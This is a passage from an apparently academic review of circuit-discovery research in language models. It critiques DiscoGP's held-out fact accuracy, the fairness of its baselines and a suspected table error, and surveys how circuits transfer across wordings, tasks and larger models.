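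DiscoGP's complements score between 39 and 52 per cent on the two-way tasks and 0.62 per cent on facts. The lowest two-way score, 39.2 per cent, is for choosing between singular and plural reflexives. A rerun by Chen and colleagues suggests that this score is below 50 per cent because the complement ignores the prompt and always prefers the same number, singular or plural, rather than because it still holds information about the right answer. In 20 searches on this task with edges alone, the complement scored 41 per cent 16 times and 59 per cent once. The two scores add up to 100, as they would if one came from always preferring the singular and the other from always preferring the plural.

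### Facts that the search has not seen

The 93.1 per cent for PARAREL is an average over the prompts that DiscoGP trained on. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues also report accuracy on held-out facts of the same kind.

| Relation | Example | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Romulus Glacier is located in (Antarctica) | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Manufacturer | Honda RA272 is produced by (Honda) | 99.4% | 95.6% |
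| Native language | The mother tongue of Victor Horta is (Dutch) | 89.7% | 93.5% |
| Language of a work | Ten Years Gone is a work written in (English) | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Record label | Johnny Carroll's record label is (Decca) | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| Kind of thing | Nucleoporin 62, a type of (protein) | 95.2% | 76.9% |
| Television network | Himalaya with Michael Palin was originally aired on (BBC) | 93.7% | 74.7% |
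| Country of origin | Mundo Obrero was from (Spain) | 90.3% | 70.7% |
| Capital | The capital city of Porto District is (Porto) | 91.1% | 69.2% |
| Named after | Rawlings Gold Glove Award, which is named for (glove) | 94.9% | 68.0% |
| Headquarters | The headquarter of Strait Shipping is located in (Wellington) | 89.8% | 62.5% |
| Capital of | Guangzhou is the capital of (Guangdong) | 94.6% | 57.7% |

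The average falls from 93.1 per cent on the training prompts to 77.6 per cent on held-out prompts. The sheaf for "capital of" gets about two in five held-out prompts wrong, all of which the full model answers correctly. For facts, the paper's main claim that sheaves preserve 93 to 100 per cent of performance therefore holds only on the training prompts.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues report a very different figure for facts, 98.5 per cent, which they describe as test accuracy. They don't explain the change in the published version. One possible explanation is that the earlier test set contained reworded prompts for facts in the training set, since the data can include several prompts for one fact. They don't describe in either version how they divided the prompts between training and test sets.

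Yu and colleagues say the drop on held-out facts is expected, and that training and test scores do not diverge this way on BLiMP or IOI. They cite Niu and colleagues, who traced a single fact to a few neurons and all of determiner–noun agreement to about the same number.

As a simplified example, suppose that recalling any capital takes 5,000 shared weights, which recognise the question and pass on the answer, and that each fact also needs 1,000 weights of its own. The search trains on eight facts. Keeping the shared weights and the 8,000 weights for those facts lowers the fidelity loss. The weights for a ninth fact, which is not in the training set, do not lower the fidelity loss but do add to the sparsity loss, so the search removes them. The resulting sheaf can recall the eight capitals but not the ninth, even though it contains all the shared weights.

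Agreement is different if the model handles it by a rule, because the same weights would link "these" to plural nouns in every sentence. A search that keeps those weights for the training sentences also keeps them for new ones. The rule still depends on which nouns are plural, but the embedding and unembedding, which are left intact, can supply at least part of that information.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because edge masks lose about as much accuracy on new facts as weight masks do. Averaged over the twelve relations, accuracy falls from 90.4 to 72.3 per cent with Edge Pruning and from 91.8 to 72.7 per cent with weight pruning. Edge Pruning leaves every weight at its trained value, so it cannot delete the weights for one fact and keep those for another inside the same MLP, but it may remove connections that only some facts use. The similar drops also suggest that the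 number of switches in a weight mask is not the main reason for its poor results on new facts, since an edge mask has far fewer. DiscoGP, which masks both weights and edges, loses the least and does best on held-out prompts for all twelve relations.

The relations also differ in how often an answer recurs. There are only a few continents, so the answer to a held-out prompt has almost certainly appeared in training with another place. Provinces and countries have one capital each, so the answer to a held-out "capital of" prompt is usually new. A subnetwork that had only learned to favour frequent answers would therefore do better on continents than on capitals. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the most common answer is right, which would show how much of the 95.6 per cent accuracy on continents depends on recall. Recurring answers do not always bring high accuracy, though, since the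 sheaf gets only 70.7 per cent of countries of origin right, and these must recur fairly often too.

Some of the held-out scores are probably imprecise as well. The "capital of" set had 234 prompts before Yu and colleagues removed those that GPT-2 small got wrong. If they held out a fifth, at most 47 prompts would be left for testing, and the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. An error of that size can't explain the 37-point gap between training and held-out prompts, but it does make the order of neighbouring relations in the table unreliable.

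### Were the baselines fair?

ACDC and EAP normally substitute values during their search, and the way researchers corrupt the prompts shows why their circuits can fail as sheaves.

For interchange ablation on IOI, Yu and colleagues (2024) change only the second mention of the repeated name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" becomes "Katie". The first clause is unchanged, so an early edge that carries the name Mary from it has the same value on both prompts. Corrupting this edge changes nothing, and ACDC drops it. When the dropped edges are then set to zero, the name is lost and the circuit has nothing to output.

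The same applies to facts, where the corrupted version of "The capital city of Canada is" is about China. Edges that carry only the information that the prompt is about a capital do not change, so nothing in the search favors keeping them. If the ACDC and EAP searches used prompts like these, their near-zero scores on PARAREL are to be expected. Yu and colleagues say that they adapted the original code to DiscoGP's tasks and settings, which leaves open whether zeros were also used in ACDC's search or only in the test.

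*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of values substituted on edges outside a circuit as part of the circuit itself. By this standard, an ACDC circuit is its edges plus interchange ablation, so setting the other edges to zero tests a different circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits that fail under zero ablation. In models with 410 million weights or more, the circuits scored at most 0.5 per cent with only the selected edges on, but between 35 and 90 per cent with all outgoing edges of the selected nodes on. Much of what the circuits needed was therefore in edges that the search had discarded, even though it had selected the nodes those edges came from.

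ACDC can also use zero ablation from the start of its search. Conmy and colleagues prefer interchange ablation but repeated their experiments with zero ablation. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, ACDC did better than two rival methods with either type of ablation. Chen and colleagues later ran ACDC on IOI with both types, using the same threshold.

| IOI search | Ablation | Accuracy | Edges kept |
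|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, 2025 comparison | zero | 51.6% | 2.45% |
| ACDC, 2026 rerun | zero | 87.5% | 6.76% |
| ACDC, 2026 rerun | interchange | 90.75% | 1.09% |
| DiscoGP, 2025 | zero | 100% | 2.03% |

The rerun does not change the ranking, since ACDC under zero ablation still needs more than three times as many edges as DiscoGP and is less accurate. But it undermines the suggestion by Yu and colleagues that greedy, threshold-based methods may not suit any kind of circuit discovery, because ACDC finds a subnetwork that does IOI fairly well alone if it is allowed to keep enough edges. Three of the people who did the rerun also worked on DiscoGP, so they had no obvious reason to favour ACDC.

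Yu and colleagues argue that their comparison favoured ACDC and EAP because it let both methods keep more edges than DiscoGP. Both did keep more edges, but a somewhat larger budget does not make up for a search with a different objective. The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG, which was available by then and usually finds more faithful circuits than EAP.

Yu and colleagues describe the Edge Pruning baseline as equivalent to DiscoGP without weight masks, but Chen and colleagues ran that version of DiscoGP 20 times per task and got much better results than those reported for Edge Pruning.

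| Task | Edge Pruning, 2025 | Edges kept | Edge-only DiscoGP, 2026 | Edges kept | Worst of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive, gender | 88.4% | 6.62% | 94.7% | 2.42% | 90.7% |
| Reflexive, number | 87.9% | 2.78% | 96.4% | 2.21% | 92.7% |
| Noun, regular | 83.7% | 2.27% | 96.7% | 1.51% | 91.0% |
| Noun, irregular | 67.1% | 2.46% | 98.7% | 1.75% | 94.0% |
| Noun after adjective | 50.3% | 7.14% | 96.4% | 2.16% | 91.7% |
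| Irregular noun after adjective | 56.3% | 12.9% | 95.0% | 2.59% | 84.0% |
| IOI | 100% | 2.97% | 99.95% | 3.04% | 99.7% |

On all six agreement patterns, the worst of the 20 later runs is more accurate than the average of the five earlier ones, and the later sheaves have fewer edges on average. A difference in test prompts could explain a few points, but is unlikely to explain a rise from 50 to 96 per cent. The earlier runs of Edge Pruning were probably poorly tuned. The 2024 version supports this, as it reports 95.5 per cent for edge pruning on reflexives with 2.87 per cent of the edges.

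On these tasks, a search can find an accurate subnetwork with edge masks alone, so the low scores for Edge Pruning in the main table do not show that weight masks are necessary.

### An error in the mean-ablation table

Yu and colleagues also compare DiscoGP with ACDC on IOI under mean ablation, which should suit ACDC better than zero ablation does. They report 100 per cent for DiscoGP and 51.6 per cent for ACDC, and conclude that DiscoGP has the same kind of advantage under both. But every ACDC figure in this comparison also appears in the main zero-ablation table, in rows for two tasks.

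| ACDC result | Accuracy | KL divergence | Complement accuracy | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, mean ablation | 51.6% | 0.120 | 41.4% | 2.45% |
| IOI, zero ablation | 51.6% | 0.730 | 50.6% | 2.45% |
| Irregular noun after adjective, zero ablation | 50.2% | 0.120 | 41.4% | 9.46% |

The accuracy and the density match the IOI row, and the other two figures match the agreement row. All four numbers are very unlikely to match by coincidence, so this looks like a copying error.

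The combination is also hard to reconcile with how GPT-2 small behaves. On an IOI prompt, the model gives the right name about 97 per cent of the probability it assigns to the two names. A subnetwork that prefers the wrong name on such a prompt has a KL divergence of at least 0.56. If it does so on 48.4 per cent of prompts, the average divergence must be at least about 0.27, more than twice the reported 0.120.

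The table therefore doesn't show how well ACDC performs under mean ablation. The closest available result is from the 2026 rerun, where ACDC reached 90.75 per cent accuracy under interchange ablation with fewer than half as many edges as DiscoGP's mean-ablation circuit. If ACDC does about as well under mean ablation, DiscoGP's advantage under substituted values is about ten points of accuracy rather than almost fifty.

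### What the scores establish

The results give good evidence that a small part of GPT-2 small can choose between two words on these grammar tasks and on IOI. They also show that a small part can recall most of the facts used to find it, but the share of new facts it recalls varies widely by relation. They do not show that such subnetworks account for zero-shot ability in general, partly because the tasks don't cover all of that ability.

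The tasks that Yu and colleagues describe as linguistic and reasoning tasks require little reasoning. IOI comes closest to a reasoning task, but even they call it rudimentary anaphora resolution, which means working out whom a sentence refers to. The model has to find the name that occurs only once. Agreement requires matching a word to an earlier one, and PARAREL requires recalling a single fact. None of the tasks requires the model to draw a conclusion from several premises or to work out one result and use it to get another.

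Even the IOI test may be easier than it looks. All 15 templates that Yu and colleagues list mention the repeated name first, so the right answer is always the second name. In "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", for example, the answer is "Justin". The 2024 version of the paper, which reports the same IOI results, states that the prompts use only this order. A subnetwork could therefore score 100 per cent by always giving the second name, without checking which name is repeated.

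Chen and colleagues largely remove this doubt for edge-only sheaves. They put the repeated name first in half of their prompts and second in the other half, so always giving the second name would score 50 per cent. Their sheaves averaged 99.95 per cent. That result does not cover the sheaf with 1.79 per cent of the weights and 2.03 per cent of the edges, which might still depend on the order of the names.

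The conclusion is also limited because Yu and colleagues left out the facts that GPT-2 small got wrong. They were unsure whether a search would be meaningful for something the model cannot do, and they do not say how many of the 9,543 prompts were left. If the model answered 30 per cent of the original prompts correctly, a sheaf with 93 per cent accuracy on those would cover 28 per cent of the full set. The sheaf would preserve nearly all of the model's correct answers, but those would be a small part of the task.

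The discarded prompts could have served as a further test. If GPT-2 small completes "The capital city of Australia is" with "Sydney", a subnetwork that answers "Canberra" would do the task better but describe the model less accurately than one that also answers "Sydney". Accuracy on prompts that the model always gets right cannot reveal this difference. DiscoGP could include the discarded prompts without changing its loss, because it trains on the model's own answers.

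In speech models, a subnetwork can outperform the model it came from. Wei and colleagues put a small trained classifier on top of the speech model Wav2Vec 2.0, and the full model identified 55.3 per cent of vowels in test recordings. After DiscoGP cut the model to 3.1 per cent of its weights and 0.6 per cent of its edges, it identified 85.6 per cent. Accuracy on consonants rose from 48.1 to 81.2 per cent.

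Wei and colleagues suggest two explanations. Choosing which weights to keep may adapt the model to the task, much as further training would, or it may remove weights that add noise. If the first explanation is right, some of the sheaf's ability comes from the search. The experiments on GPT-2 small could hardly reveal such an effect, because the full model gets nearly every prompt right and the sheaf has almost no room to do better.

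## Do the findings hold for new prompts, harder tasks and larger models?

The sheaves described so far come from GPT-2 small and two speech models, and the prompts for GPT-2 small follow a few fixed patterns. On PARAREL, the sheaves recalled far fewer new facts than facts from the training prompts. Subnetworks might also fail on other wordings of the same task, on harder questions or in larger models. Most of the evidence on these possible failures comes from circuits rather than sheaves.

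### New wordings of the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits on one version of a task and scored them on other versions. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what one of the boxes contains. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out tasks that a model does badly. For each version, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to choose 5 per cent of the edges, and kept another 200 prompts for testing.

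The IOI versions include both orders of the names. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the correct name first, and "When John and Mary went to the store" has the repeated name first. The passive version ends in "John was given drink by". The filler version inserts "Mary was talking on the phone" before John acts, and the letter version replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit in GPT-2 small.

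| Circuit from | Right name first | Repeated name first | Passive | Filler | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Repeated name first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Filler | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The circuit found on prompts with the repeated name first scores best or second best on every version. On passive sentences it scores 0.85, while the circuit found on passive sentences scores only 0.52. EAP-IG therefore missed a better circuit of the same size for the passive. Some of the low scores in the table reflect this kind of search failure rather than a change of mechanism.

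The filler lengthens the prompt and also mentions Mary a second time. Both names now occur twice, so the model can no longer find the answer by discarding the repeated name. GPT-2 small gets 68 per cent of these prompts right, compared with about 99 per cent of ordinary ones.

Measuring each edge's effect directly gives better circuits for GPT-2 small, but they still differ in how well they transfer. The circuit found on prompts with the right name first scores 0.87 on those prompts and 0.54 on prompts with the repeated name first. The circuit found on prompts with the repeated name first scores 0.94 on those prompts and 0.93 on the other order. This second result is mildly reassuring about the IOI sheaf of Yu and colleagues, since their prompts all mention the repeated name first. It doesn't establish that the sheaf would transfer too, because the sheaf has fewer edges and has to work with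 everything else set to zero.

In the two larger models, word order and voice matter much less. Every circuit found with either word order or with the passive scores at least 0.85 on the other two versions. But these circuits also have many more edges. Five per cent of the edges is about 1,600 in GPT-2 small and about 80,000 in Llama 3.1 8B. A larger circuit has more room for parts that only some wordings need.

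Rai and colleagues also tested whether circuits transfer between pairs of versions. They count a circuit as failing to transfer if, on the other version, it scores lower than that version's own circuit by more than the noise, which they estimate by resampling the test prompts. Across the four tasks, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7.

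The 86 one-way results are weaker evidence of narrow circuits than they seem, because a mediocre circuit can fail the criterion without being narrow. In Llama, the circuit from prompts with the right name first scores 0.85 on both word orders, but it counts as a failure because the other order's own circuit scores 0.99. In arithmetic, both one-way results come from circuits that score at least 0.90 and fall short by only about 0.03.

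A difference in quality less easily explains the pairs that fail in both directions, since the better of two general circuits should work on both versions. In all three models, transfer between names and letters fails both ways. The two circuits in GPT-2 small have an overlap of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts and 0.03 for random sets of edges. Entity binding can also depend strongly on position. In Qwen2.5, a circuit from questions about the third of eight boxes scores 1.08 on that box but only 0.39 on the eighth. The eighth box's own circuit scores 0.93 on the eighth box. Two of the seven cases are less clear, because one of the failing circuits scores above 0.90 and misses the cut-off by less than two percentage points.

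### Grouping the prompts before the search

Most searches average each edge's score over all the prompts, which can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding, in equal parts and searching for a single circuit. In Llama, the addition circuit scores −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scores 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size from the mixture scores 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28 per cent are in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a varied set of prompts and still contain two mechanisms.

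To address this, they group the prompts and then find a circuit for each group. They run EAP-IG on every prompt separately and record the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score. They then reduce each prompt's set to 20 numbers and group the prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

The method separates different tasks perfectly. On the seven pairs of versions that failed both ways, it puts nearly all prompts into groups dominated by one version. The resulting circuits clearly divide the two versions in four of these seven cases, compared with two when the prompts are split at random. For the other 129 pairs, the groups are not consistently more distinct than random ones. When the prompts came from a single task, Rai and colleagues had to fix the number of groups in advance because the automatic choice produced too many. They leave open how to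 assign a new prompt to a group, so the method can describe the variety in a set of prompts but cannot yet predict which circuit will work on a new one.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

A change of wording can also make a task much harder for the model. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on the same arithmetic problems written in digits and in words. Each prompt contained one worked example, so the test was not strictly zero-shot. The median model solved 87 per cent of the problems in digits, 36 per cent in English words, 18 per cent in Spanish and 7 per cent in Italian.

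For each format, de Varda and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. These sets contain no edges or attention heads, so they are not circuits in the sense used here. The English set had an average overlap of 0.145 with the set for digits, so the two sets shared about a quarter of their neurons. The Spanish and Italian sets had overlaps of 0.078 and 0.069, while two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.005.

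Models with a higher overlap were also better at sums written in English words, with a correlation of 0.75. Differences in general capability might explain this correlation, but not the similar pattern within single models. A model almost always got a sum in words wrong when it made little use of its neurons for digits. It was right more often when it used them heavily, but still often failed. So when a subnetwork doesn't work for a new wording, the cause may be a limit of the model rather than of the search for the subnetwork.

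Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, report similar circuits for problems written in digits and in number words. They applied EAP-IG to edges in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, using mostly small problems such as "2 * 1 + 3". When the model only had to spell out the same expression, the search found a different circuit. In these experiments, the circuit depended more on the required operation than on the symbols. De Varda and colleagues may have found smaller overlaps because they used harder problems, with two- or three-digit numbers, or because they studied neurons rather than edges.

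Kisako and colleagues also included school word problems from GSM-Plus. They scored only the first token after "The answer is", so the model had to answer without writing any steps. A circuit for this task covers only what the model can work out before writing its first word, which is less than it can do when it reasons in text.

### One circuit per question

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The questions share a format but require different knowledge, so there is little reason to expect one small circuit for all of them. Wu and Barez instead looked for a separate circuit for each question, which they called a query circuit. They used 1,595 questions from nine categories, including medicine, astronomy and international law. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has 386,713 edges.

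Performance here is the logit of the right option minus the average logit of the three wrong ones. The corrupted prompt keeps the four options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The score is the bounded measure introduced earlier, which Wu and Barez call normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF). If the full model's performance is 5 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, a circuit with a performance of 3.4 or 6.6 on the original prompt scores 0.6.

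Running EAP-IG on a single question works poorly, because the scores from one prompt are noisy. It needs about 200,000 edges, or 52 per cent of the total, to reach 0.6. Wu and Barez get much smaller circuits with a method they call best-of-N sampling:

1. GPT-4o writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG scores the edges for each of the ten wordings, which gives ten candidate circuits.
3. Each candidate runs on the original question, and the one with the highest NDF becomes the query circuit.

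These circuits average about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 per cent of the total. In Llama-3-8B, 5,000 edges are only 0.3 per cent of the total, and the average is about 0.4.

Picking the best of ten circuits raises the score, because the same question is used to choose the circuit and to test it. The best of ten random circuits stays near 0.2 until it has more than 50,000 edges, so luck doesn't fully explain the score. But a fairer test would evaluate the circuit on a wording that wasn't used to choose it.

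A circuit that scores 0.6 also doesn't necessarily answer 60 per cent of questions correctly, and may even prefer the wrong options on average. Suppose that, on average, the model favours the right option by 1 when given the question and disfavours it by 3 without the question. A circuit that disfavours the right option by 0.6 then scores 0.6. Random circuits score 0.1 to 0.2 rather than 0, as does the model with the circuit removed. Unlike in the PARAREL experiments, the average includes questions that the model gets wrong, so a high score means that the circuit reproduces the model's preference, whether or not that preference is correct.

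The corrupted prompt further limits what the 1.3 per cent covers. This prompt keeps the options and the answer format, so edges that only handle the format can be left out of the circuit without lowering its performance. Wu and Barez say their circuits capture the interaction between the question and the options. If researchers instead changed the labels from letters to numbers, as the benchmark *MIB* does, they would mainly find edges that match labels.

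Finding a separate circuit for each question also loses most of the usefulness of a task circuit. Researchers can use the IOI circuit to make a prediction about a new IOI sentence and check it, but a circuit for a question about supernovae gives them no prediction for a question about trade law. A single-question circuit is also easier to fit because it only has to reproduce one number, which many sets of 5,000 edges could do. Finding a small circuit for each question doesn't show that a small part of the model handles MMLU, because 1,595 such circuits could share a common core or together cover most of the edges.

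For one indirect object identification (IOI) sentence in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez compared the general IOI circuit with circuits from that sentence and from five other IOI sentences. Each circuit had 500 edges, and all seven shared 66 of them. Chance could not produce that much overlap, but the shared edges make up only 13 per cent of each circuit, even though every IOI prompt needs the same skill. Circuits for exam questions probably overlap less.

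Even a circuit for a single question may depend on its wording. If EAP-IG's scores differed between paraphrases only by noise, averaging them over the ten wordings should give a better circuit, but on these questions it did no better than using the original wording alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. Searching over many varied texts has the opposite drawback of adding irrelevant parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, found that circuits from real-world text in GPT-2 small include parts for skills unrelated to the intended one.

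Researchers have only begun to apply circuits to reasoning and longer answers. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a method that builds a separate circuit for each sentence of a model's written reasoning and compares the sequence of circuits with the text. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports a subgraph of 10,699 edges that preserves much of a model's tendency to refuse requests in freely written answers. Refusal is only one property of an answer, so a subgraph that preserves it may not be able to write a good answer on its own.

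### Models with billions of weights

Bhaskar and colleagues searched for circuits in CodeLlama-13B, which has more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions with three to six values and up to three levels of nesting. Unlike IOI or agreement, this can require using one result to work out another. Edge Pruning found one circuit for zero-shot prompts and another for few-shot prompts with three solved examples. The table also gives results for the edges the two circuits share.

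| Subnetwork | Edges | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, few-shot | Same answer as full model, zero-shot | Same answer as full model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero-shot circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

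Each circuit has less than 0.04 per cent of the model's edges, yet comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. The zero-shot circuit's accuracy is only 2.75 points lower than the model's, but it gives a different answer on 10 per cent of prompts. If every answer is either true or false, the model must be right and the circuit wrong on about 6.4 per cent of prompts, and the reverse must be true on about 3.6 per cent.

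The two circuits share 63 per cent of the smaller one's edges, and their overlap is 0.35. Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model largely uses the same mechanism with and without examples. There is some support for this in the fact that the model gets 72.5 per cent of zero-shot prompts right with the shared edges alone.

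But the circuits are not interchangeable. The few-shot circuit is 3.5 points less accurate than the zero-shot circuit on zero-shot prompts, but almost 13 points more accurate on few-shot prompts. The zero-shot circuit even does worse with examples than without them, while the full model improves by more than 7 points. The zero-shot circuit evidently lacks edges that the model needs to benefit from examples. It is unclear how much of the remaining difference is due to the prompts without knowing how closely two searches on the same kind of prompt would agree.

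The 0.04 per cent figure also makes the circuits look smaller than they are. The zero-shot circuit has the same number of edges as the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand, but the IOI circuit makes up 3 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small because that model is much smaller. Each edge in CodeLlama-13B also carries a larger vector, with 5,120 numbers compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Density is therefore a poor way to compare circuits across models of different sizes.

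Circuits in other large models have many more edges. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) studied gender prediction in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. Some prompts depend on the meaning of a word, as in "The sister is nice, isn't", and others on a stereotype, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't". They used EAP-IG to build circuits in steps of 10,000 edges and looked for the smallest that recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. In these models, 10,000 edges are less than 1 per cent of the total, and 100,000 are less than 7 per cent.

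Even Veloso and Schütze's smallest circuits have about ten times as many edges as the zero-shot circuit in CodeLlama-13B, although choosing a pronoun seems easier than evaluating a nested expression. The method is probably part of the reason, since the circuit sizes start at 10,000 edges and EAP-IG scores edges instead of training a mask. They also found that circuits for stereotypes and for word meanings can largely replace each other. In Llama, a circuit for stating the gender of people such as nurses fully recovered the model's performance on prompts where a pronoun reveals the gender. This suggests that removing the circuit for a stereotype would also damage the model's knowledge of which words are male or female.

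These larger circuits all used substitute values, and the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues failed without such values. The evidence therefore suggests that a circuit of a few thousand edges suffices in models with billions of weights when substitute values are supplied, but it doesn't show that those edges could do the task alone.

### The distance to frontier models

CodeLlama-13B, released in 2023, is the largest model whose own edges any of these experiments traced. Most of the other experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Punzo and colleagues, for example, studied nouns for living and nonliving things in two models with 4 billion weights and one with 3 billion. De Varda and colleagues identified sets of neurons in models with up to 32 billion weights.

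Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report circuits in models with up to 70 billion weights. These circuits consist of features in transcoders, which are separate networks trained to approximate the model's internal activity, so they cannot show that a small part of the model itself is enough to perform a task. The transcoders also leave 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in that activity unexplained, and the circuits omit the attention heads.

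A 70-billion-weight model has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 1,600 in CodeLlama-13B, and so roughly ten times as many edges to search. Frontier models are probably larger still, but their developers generally publish neither the weights nor the number of weights, so outside researchers cannot run these searches on them. Kimi K2, a 2025 model with public weights, has about a trillion weights, some 75 times as many as CodeLlama-13B. It also activates only some of its weights for each token, so its computation graph changes from one token to the next, whereas the models in the edge experiments above use the same graph for every token.

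The gap in tasks is at least as wide. Apart from the work on refusal and written reasoning, every result in this section depends on the model's choice of a single token, often between two candidates. The hardest of these tasks are Boolean expressions and exam questions. Frontier models write long answers, use tools and work on software for hours, with each step depending on thousands of earlier tokens, but none of the circuits described here has done anything like this.

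## Does a task have one subnetwork or many?

Suppose that a model answers correctly whenever at least one of two paths, A and B, carries the right answer to the output:

Y = A or B

If paths A and B can each carry the task on every prompt, either is sufficient and neither is necessary, since the model still answers correctly after losing one of them. Two searches could then return subnetworks with no edge in common, and both would be right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "overdetermination" for behaviour with several pathways that are each sufficient.

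Only A and B together pass the complement test, so a search that rewards completeness should return both paths. If it returns two different subnetworks that are each complete, the model must be computing something other than "A or B".

### Backup heads and parallel paths

A spare path may work all the time or only when another path fails. Suppose paths A and B can each add 3 to the logit difference between Mary and John. If they work in parallel, both add 3 on an ordinary run. If B is a backup, only A adds 3 on an ordinary run, and B adds 3 when A is switched off.

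Wang and colleagues saw some heads in GPT-2 small take over the copying of names after an ablation. These heads are backups, since they contribute little before the ablation. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who ablated important heads and layers, saw other parts compensate, and named this the hydra effect.

Two common tests give the same result whether B is a backup for A or a parallel path. Removing A leaves a logit difference of 3, and running B alone also gives 3. Running B alone cannot distinguish the two cases because it sets everything outside B to zero, including A, and losing A activates a backup. Telling them apart requires measuring B's contribution while A is still working.

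### Every circuit in a small network

In a very small network, researchers can test every subnetwork. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR. They then ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found that 85 computed XOR without error.

XOR is a simple function, so some duplication is unavoidable. The network's 18 connections have 262,144 possible subsets, but a function of two binary inputs can have only 16 truth tables. The count also includes circuits that are not minimal, so some of the 85 circuits may be smaller working circuits with idle connections added.

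A single circuit can also have many explanations of how it works. Méloux and colleagues labelled the neurons of each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 labellings per circuit that fit the neurons' activity. If each labelled circuit counts as one explanation, no network had exactly one, and the median number rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

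Networks that learned several logic gates in parallel, however, had fewer explanations the more gates they learned, up to four, perhaps because they had less capacity to spare. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has far more tasks to learn, so it is hard to predict from them how many subnetworks it has for each task. Size alone does not seem to reduce the number to one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with about 117,000 weights to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

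### A search that avoids earlier answers

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative subnetworks in GPT-2 small. Their target is an assumption they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, that each ability of a language model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. They used DiscoGP with edge masks only and added a penalty for reusing edges. If R is the set of edges in the sheaves already found, |E| the number of edges in the model and σ(l) the probability that an edge's switch is on, the penalty is

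L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l), summed over the edges in R

The search adds λ_o times this amount to DiscoGP's usual loss, which already includes a penalty of λ_s / |E| for each edge. Keeping a new edge reduces the total loss if it lowers the fidelity and completeness losses by more than λ_s / |E|, while a used edge has to lower them by more than (λ_s + λ_o) / |E|. The search therefore replaces a used edge if it can find a substitute that works nearly as well, and keeps it otherwise.

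For IOI this produced sheaf A with 1,158 edges and sheaf B with 1,289. Both score 100 per cent, and they share only 96 edges, an overlap (IoU) of 4.1 per cent. That is clearly more than chance, although Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491), with a standard deviation of about 6.5, and have an overlap of 1.9 per cent.

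The penalty had a similar effect on other tasks. The table compares searches with and without the penalty, first for two sheaves and then for series of 20.

| Task | Overlap of two, no penalty | Overlap of two, penalty | Edges in all 20, no penalty | Edges in all 20, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 18.5% | 4.1% | 20 | 11 |
| Reflexive, gender | 21.0% | 6.2% | 21 | 15 |
| Reflexive, number | 21.1% | 5.3% | 26 | 10 |
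| Noun, regular | 22.8% | 5.8% | 17 | 17 |
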